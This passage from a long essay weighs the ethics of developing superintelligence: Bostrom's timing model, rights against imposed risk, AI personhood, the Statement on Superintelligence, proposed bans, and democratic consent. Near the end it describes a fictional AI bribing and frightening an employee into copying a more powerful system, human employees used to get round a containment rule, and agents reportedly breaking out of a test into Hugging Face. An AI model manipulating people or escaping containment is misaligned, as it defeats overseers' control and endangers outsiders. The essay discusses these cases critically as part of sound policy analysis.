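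The gunman is the better comparison, because a government that closes a laboratory actively uses force. But it matters why the rescue has to stop. Suppose a police officer blocks an ambulance whose driver was about to speed through a crowded market, and the patient inside dies. The officer prevented a rescue, as the gunman did, but he did not wrong the patient, because she had no right to be saved by a driver running over shoppers. Likewise, people who die during a delay lose a rescue that would have risked everyone else's life without their agreement.

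This defence of a ban has limits. If the ambulance had a one in a billion chance of hitting anybody, the officer ought to let it through, because a rule against risks that small would stop everyone from driving to a hospital. And if constraints on harming people can be overridden to prevent a catastrophe, as many of their defenders accept, then 62 million deaths a year are surely enough to count as one.

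The size of the risk matters even to someone who takes rights seriously. A 1 per cent risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Delaying superintelligence by a year would allow at most 62 million deaths, and that many only if it would have prevented every death from its first day. If the risk is 20 per cent and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the delay prevents 160 million expected deaths, so waiting is better even if killing is no worse than letting die. If the risk is 5 per cent, a tenth of it is half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths, so if the delay allows the full 62 million deaths, waiting loses more lives than it saves. Someone who still wants to wait then has to argue that the 40 million deaths count for more because the developer would be killing those people.

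Bostrom has used a similar distinction himself. Answering the commenter who proposed killing 97 per cent of humanity at random, he suggested that going out and killing people might differ from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the results were identical. That could excuse a government that decides not to ban superintelligence, but not the company that builds and launches it, because the company creates the risk itself rather than allowing others to create it.

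### Future people

Bostrom's calculations count only people who already exist. He leaves future generations, who make up almost everyone who might ever live, for later work. On LessWrong he wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct, only that it deserves some weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the narrower focus more firmly. It justifies faster AI development by the benefits to billions of people alive today, and adds that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone bases a decision on what may happen over billions of years.

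A modest concern for future people greatly lengthens the best wait before launching superintelligence. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

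If only humanity's survival counts, the acceptable risk is lower still but not zero, because something else might destroy humanity during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose that each year other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction and safety research again removes a tenth of the AI risk. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1 per cent. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than this, and the same gap appears between Bostrom's figures and the commenter's.

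Whether future people have rights against the risk is a different question from whether their lives have value. If everyone dies in 2030, the only victims are the people killed, because nobody will be born in 2100 to be wronged. Extinction may be far worse than the sum of those deaths, but it is hard to explain the extra badness as a violation of anybody's rights.

Future people have a much clearer complaint if humanity survives in a terrible condition. Another LessWrong commenter feared that a few powerful people would control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models contain no outcome worse than death, so they leave this possibility out. People born into that world would suffer from a decision made before their birth, so they could never have accepted the risk.

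A different decision in 2030 would have led different couples to meet, so those particular people owe their existence to the launch. The launch can still wrong them, just as slavery wrongs a child who exists only because her parents met as slaves on the same plantation.

### AI systems that might be persons

Bostrom also sets aside minds that run on computers, which he groups with simulation theory and aliens as too exotic for his paper. A superintelligence might have such a mind. If it had interests of its own, they would be the interests of the product itself, not of a user or provider.

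Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers AI systems that might reasonably be thought to deserve as much moral consideration as human beings, or equally reasonably to deserve far less. He thinks progress in AI will probably produce such systems. Their owners would then face a dilemma, because treating the systems as persons may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while not treating them as persons may mean committing terrible wrongs against persons.

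The dilemma applies to the pause that Bostrom recommends. He expects safety to improve fastest when researchers can confine the finished system, probe it for failures and reshape it. If the system is a person, they will be experimenting on someone they hold captive. But if they forgo the experiments and the system is not a person, they will endanger eight billion people to protect a machine that feels nothing.

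Schwitzgebel thinks that creating a humanlike AI system would increase a developer's obligations to it, so the developer could not avoid them by saying that the system owes its existence to the company. If people created an AI system that was psychologically like a human being, they would be responsible for its existence and largely for its happiness or misery. They would therefore owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children.

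Researchers could ask the system whether it agrees to the tests, but they trained it and could have trained it to say yes. In a novel by Douglas Adams, diners meet an animal that was bred to want to be eaten and cheerfully recommends parts of its own body. Most readers find this worse than eating ordinary meat, or at least no better, because the breeders produced the animal's agreement for their own convenience.

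Companion chatbots raised a milder version of this problem, since they can create the attachment that their makers then cite as evidence of demand. But their users had lives and wishes before they downloaded the app and can compare those wishes with their present ones, while an AI system may have no earlier wishes to compare. Parents also shape what their children want, but they can rarely choose which requests a child will never refuse, and most children eventually disagree with them about something.

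A system's denials are no more reliable than its agreement. Schwitzgebel describes a reply that GPT-3, an early language model, generated to some philosophers' essays about it. The reply included claims that GPT-3 was not conscious, could not feel pain, and was responding only to defend its honour. A developer who does not accept the reply as evidence that GPT-3 had honour to defend should not accept it as evidence about pain either.

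Developers could make a system's answers somewhat more informative by not training it on questions about its own treatment, and by checking whether it ever refuses. They would learn nothing from its agreement if it agreed in the same words to a harmless test, a painful one and permanent deletion. They would have more reason to take its refusals seriously if it accepted some tests and refused others for consistent reasons, though they still wouldn't know whether it was a person.

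## The Statement on Superintelligence and public consent

Bostrom's calculation shows how people might gain from a risky launch, but not who would have to agree to it. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter saying that superintelligence should not be developed without public agreement.

### What the signatories want

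The Statement on Superintelligence asks governments to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. Most scientists must agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and the plan must have "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so companies could still build narrower systems, such as ones that design medicines.

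*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second. If scientists agreed that a system was safe but most people still didn't want machines to take over their work, the prohibition would stay in force. The second condition also matters if "safely" allows a small risk, because scientists may be able to estimate a 1 per cent risk but have no authority to accept it for everyone else.

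Neither condition is precise. The signatories did not specify how large a majority counts as strong buy-in, or whether Americans alone could supply it.

Some critics think a prohibition could never work. Alvy (2025), in the Spanish blog post *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, compares it to banning rain in Galicia. But developing superintelligence, unlike rain, requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track those chips, inspect large data centres and forbid training runs above a set size. They admit that better algorithms could weaken the treaty and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

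Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that recent security incidents were mostly engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). If he is right, the incidents do little to support a prohibition, but they also do little to show that the public accepts whatever risk there is.

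### Coxon's resignation and the bill in Congress

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Current employees backed him up in public. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. According to TechCentral.ie, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent.

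These numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. Coxon and Hubinger both added that current models pose no threat of extinction. Coxon had no obvious financial motive, since Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, before any of his shares vested. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about the pressure to do so later. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes one critic as saying he had offered no solutions, which is unfair because he suggested a temporary pause on improving models.

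The estimates matter to the argument from accepted risk because people who think the system they're building has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone can't claim that the danger to outsiders was unforeseeable. Their willingness to take the risk doesn't oblige anyone else to accept it. Coxon made a similar point when he objected to such a gamble starting "from a private company's Slack".

Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes further than the Statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and that its supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could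 face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence much more broadly than FLI does. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models might meet that definition, so a person could sign the Statement and sensibly oppose the bill.

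The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress when it appeared. Democrats won both houses on 3 November, as HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) reported, and Representative Yassamin Ansari urged them to make a pause their first priority. But Landes (2026) notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes them. President Trump could also veto a new bill. He has called claims about AI risk a "hoax", according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and the accord he published in September, which six AI companies signed, is voluntary.

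By late November, even Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, was warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down.

### A veto for everyone

In medicine, the need for consent gives each patient a veto over their own treatment, whatever other patients think. Hansson, who proposed the fair exchange of risks discussed in the case of driverless taxis, argued in 2006 that such individual vetoes cannot work for large engineering projects.

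If everyone affected by a large project could veto it, almost none would be built. Suppose a new railway exposes a million people to a tiny risk, and each of them independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing. The chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 22,000. But if the builders go ahead despite some refusals, the people who refused cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent.

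Hansson also pointed out that it is often unclear who belongs to the affected group, but superintelligence would affect everybody. His other objection, which applies with more force, is that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they may have wanted a say in shaping it. If a company asked the public to vote on its superintelligence, voters could not choose the narrower tools that many of the Statement's signatories prefer.

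Individuals can still consent to risks they can avoid. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) think informed consent may be possible for workers who handle nanomaterials and consumers who buy products containing them, depending on whether they have real alternatives and room to reflect. An AI company's customers are in a similar position when they choose a chatbot, but not when the company risks a disaster that would kill them whether or not they use it.

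### Häggström's answer

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver stuck at an opening bridge. He could save five minutes by jumping the gap, with a 1 per cent chance of killing himself and the family in the back. He asks for their permission, which any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release a new model. The model's benefits are far greater than five minutes saved, but eight billion lives are at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, hasn't asked for permission to risk them.

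Häggström accepts Hansson's dilemma and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit decisions on this scale. He still thinks companies would need the population's collective consent, reached democratically, even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, because advanced AI would transform work and the rest of society. He thinks this requires elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he saw nothing like that in August 2025.

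The American elections of November 2026 came somewhat closer to measuring public consent, but not very close. Landes reports that communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Most of those voters were worried about electricity bills, noise and local infrastructure, so we can infer little from their votes about their views on superintelligence.

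Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, suggests a more practical version, in which elected officials, who are supposed to look after the public, decide for it, since sending a consent form to every American would be hopeless. This may be a good way to make the decision, but calling it "democratic consent" is slightly misleading, because it isn't consent in the sense that matters to the argument from accepted risk. A woman who votes for a senator because of his views on hospitals has not agreed to a 2 per cent chance of extinction. If the senator's vote binds her, it is because he has democratic authority over her, as he does when he votes for a tax she opposes.

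### The Faust parameter

Some risk of catastrophe is unavoidable. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war, and nobody should stay at home for that reason. But a one in a million chance that an AI model kills everybody amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He does not treat this calculation as decisive, since philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses.

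The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He puts his own at 2 per cent, arguing that humanity faces other threats to its survival and that AI might save it from them. Häggström says only that his own is well below his estimate of the current risk, which is in double digits.

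The parameter is useful for comparing attitudes to risk, but it does not settle whether anyone may impose a risk on people who would accept only a lower one. Suppose three people would accept risks of up to 0.1, 2 and 10 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, the second and third are willing and the first is not. The first person is in the position of Häggström's passenger, except that the other people in the taxi have told the driver to jump.

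Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If 2 per cent is acceptable for one model, companies may assume it is acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's model too. If the releases carry independent risks, the chance of catastrophe after n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk of each one:

| Releases | At 2% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
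| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% |

If each release carries a 2 per cent risk, humanity has a slightly better than even chance of surviving 34 releases, but the chance falls below even at 35. To limit the total risk of 35 releases to 2 per cent, a person could accept a risk of only about 1 in 1,700 from each. Somebody would still have to divide that total among rival companies, as the invented city had to divide its risk limit among three taxi companies.

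These figures could be too high because they assume that the risk from each release is independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that today's training methods have a flaw that would cause extinction at the first release. If humanity survives that release, the methods don't have the flaw, so later releases add no risk and the total stays at 2 per cent. Real risks probably fall between this case and full independence. But surviving the releases so far is little reassurance, because if Coxon and Hubinger are right that current models couldn't cause extinction, humanity would have survived them even if the methods were flawed. And if each model is more capable than the one before, the risk per release may rise.

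Repeated releases also limit what any vote could authorise, because people who agreed to one release at a 2 per cent risk have not agreed to the other 34.

### Whether a majority can agree for everyone

If the whole world voted on a launch with a 2 per cent risk and 60 per cent said yes, over three billion people would be outvoted. If each of them has a claim not to be exposed to that risk, the majority can't waive that claim for them, any more than Thomson's neighbours could vote to open the box on someone else's porch. Dworkin's idea of rights as trumps also supports this conclusion.

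But that reasoning assumes that the right exists, and many people who vote yes will deny that it does. They may think that nobody has a right against a 2 per cent risk when the benefits are so large, or that dying people have a right to the cures. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron built his defence of majority rule, and his case against letting judges strike down laws, on disagreements like this one. He argued that citizens who take rights seriously still disagree in good faith about what rights people have, so an appeal to rights cannot settle the matter by itself, and somebody has to decide. A vote gives every citizen's view equal weight. Leaving the decision to a supreme court doesn't avoid majority rule, since judges who disagree also decide by majority vote.

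On Waldron's argument, the 60 per cent are deciding, for the purposes of law, whether the minority has a right, rather than waiving a right it has. They may be mistaken, in which case the launch wrongs the people who voted no even though the decision was legitimate.

He also distinguished the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake, since these are often different groups. If Grok's users voted to allow sexual deepfakes, they would be voting away protection that other people needed. Voters who approve a superintelligence also risk their own lives, so their judgement is more trustworthy than that of shareholders who mostly put other people at risk. But the risk is not equally bad for everyone. An old voter may risk a few years of life for the chance of centuries more, while small children have the most to lose and cannot vote.

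Waldron limited his case to societies with working democratic institutions and a general respect for rights. The world has no such institutions. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion. A single country's election is no substitute. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, so a bare majority would be about 78 million people, or roughly 1 per cent of humanity. An American vote might settle what Americans owe each other, but it gives a farmer in Kenya who took no part in it no reason to accept the result.

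The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has a milder form of the same problem, because its governing council would start with only the United States and China. Other countries would have some grounds to complain about being left out. But the council would be stopping companies from endangering their people, and a government needs much less authority from foreigners to protect them than to put them at risk.

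### A decision nobody can revisit

Majority rule is easier to accept because the losing side can try to reverse the decision later. Opponents of a new tax can campaign against it and repeal it if they win the next election. If launching a superintelligent system kills everyone, neither the majority nor the minority can reverse the decision.

The two possible mistakes are therefore unequal. If a country wrongly bans superintelligence, it can later lift the ban. Even the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would last only until Congress repealed it. This also means that repeated votes favour supporters of a launch, who need to win only once. If they have an independent 20 per cent chance of winning each annual vote, they have about an 89 per cent chance of winning at least once in ten years, so the launch would probably happen even though most votes had gone against it.

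An obvious answer is to read "strong public buy-in" as requiring more than a bare majority, perhaps two-thirds in two votes several years apart. Waldron would object that such rules give some votes more weight than others, since 34 per cent can block 66 per cent. This objection is serious when the existing state of affairs is unjust, as when a minority of American senators blocked civil rights laws for decades. Delay has victims here too, because people who die waiting for a cure cannot vote again. But a society that waited too long could still correct its mistake, which would be impossible after extinction.

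Democracies already make some decisions that are irreversible for the people they kill, such as going to war, so irreversibility alone doesn't disqualify a vote. But it does justify asking for more agreement as the number of people who could lose everything grows, up to the case where everyone would die and no one could object afterward.

### What nuclear power shows

Supporters of majority consent can point to nuclear power, which governments have imposed on millions of people who never individually agreed to live near a reactor. Few people think every neighbour should have had a veto. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 per cent against opening the completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never produced nuclear electricity. If the vote had gone the other way, nearly half of the voters would have had to live with a risk they had rejected, and most of them would probably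 have accepted the result as legitimate.

The risks from nuclear power and superintelligence differ greatly in size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For the country's roughly 94 reactors, that means at most about one a century. The risk adds up across reactors and years, but the damage is limited. Researchers could not clearly attribute any deaths to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Scher and colleagues point out that regulators strictly control nuclear risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people.

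A country can also close its reactors, as Germany did in 2023. Its authority to accept a risk is weakest when the risk crosses a border. Many Austrians have campaigned for years against the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, on which they have no vote, and the Czechs' approval of the plant doesn't resolve their objection. Superintelligence puts every country in the same position, because its people are exposed to risks from systems built abroad and have no vote on them.

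The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a closer but less encouraging precedent. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but concluded that this was very unlikely. Häggström notes that a report published the following year still called for further work on the question. The American government conducted the test in secret, without asking even its own voters.

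### What the polls measure

By late 2026 there were many American polls on AI. They measured at least two different things, though campaigners often cited them as if they all measured the same one. People's willingness to bear the risk is a third.

The first is belief in the danger. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The gap is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to events over the summer, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

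The second is support for limits. FLI's own poll, released with the Statement, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) gives as "fast, unregulated development". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent could include people with no opinion and people who want fast development with some rules.

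Later polls point in the same direction but disagree about how far to go:

- In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the pause and the ban. The poll came out nearly two weeks before the bill's introduction, so voters were presumably judging a short description.
- The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
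- In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
- Later that month, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as reported by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

People can support limits on AI without caring strongly about them. In Jain's survey, only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely. They may feel powerless or not quite believe their own answer. Either way, they are not yet the engaged and informed electorate that Häggström wants.

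To measure willingness to bear the risk, a pollster would have to specify both the risk and the reward, for example by asking whether people would accept a 2 per cent chance that everyone dies by 2035 in return for a 98 per cent chance of a cure for most diseases. The answers above don't show how people would reply, because someone who thinks extinction is likely might still want to take the chance, and someone who thinks it very unlikely might refuse on principle.

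Even a clear yes to a pollster would be only an opinion, and it would not give any company permission to do anything. Polls also can't serve as the foundation for the right, because if opposition to superintelligence fell from 64 per cent to 30 per cent next year, each remaining opponent's objection would be just as strong. Polls can still show that nobody may assume the public has agreed.

### An AI that has to ask first

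Another way round Hansson's dilemma would be to apply the individual veto to what an AI system does instead of to the decision to build it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe such a norm as a social taboo in one of their fictional accounts of how AI might kill everyone, though they don't recommend it as a policy. Under the taboo, an autonomous system with general abilities beyond those of humans may not affect a person unless that person has agreed to the effect in advance. It can make suggestions for a human to approve, or act freely in closed facilities where everyone has consented to deal with it. Narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, are exempt.

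The norm is attractive because people could refuse the technology without stopping it for others. Taken literally, though, it has the same problem as a right against every risk, because even an AI that books the last table at a restaurant affects the next person who calls. The norm would have to cover only effects that people have a claim against, and people would still disagree about which effects those are.

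In the story, companies get around the rule without breaking it by keeping their systems inside the facilities and having them send instructions to human employees, who carry them out in the outside world. A person always takes the last step, but the systems make the decisions, and the people affected have not agreed to any of it. The taboo finally collapses when a supposedly narrow social media system bribes and frightens an employee into copying the more powerful system.

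A version that closed the first loophole would also have to cover what employees do on a system's instructions. The second loophole is harder to close, because a rule about what a system may do protects outsiders only while the system follows it or its containment works. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated inside a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.
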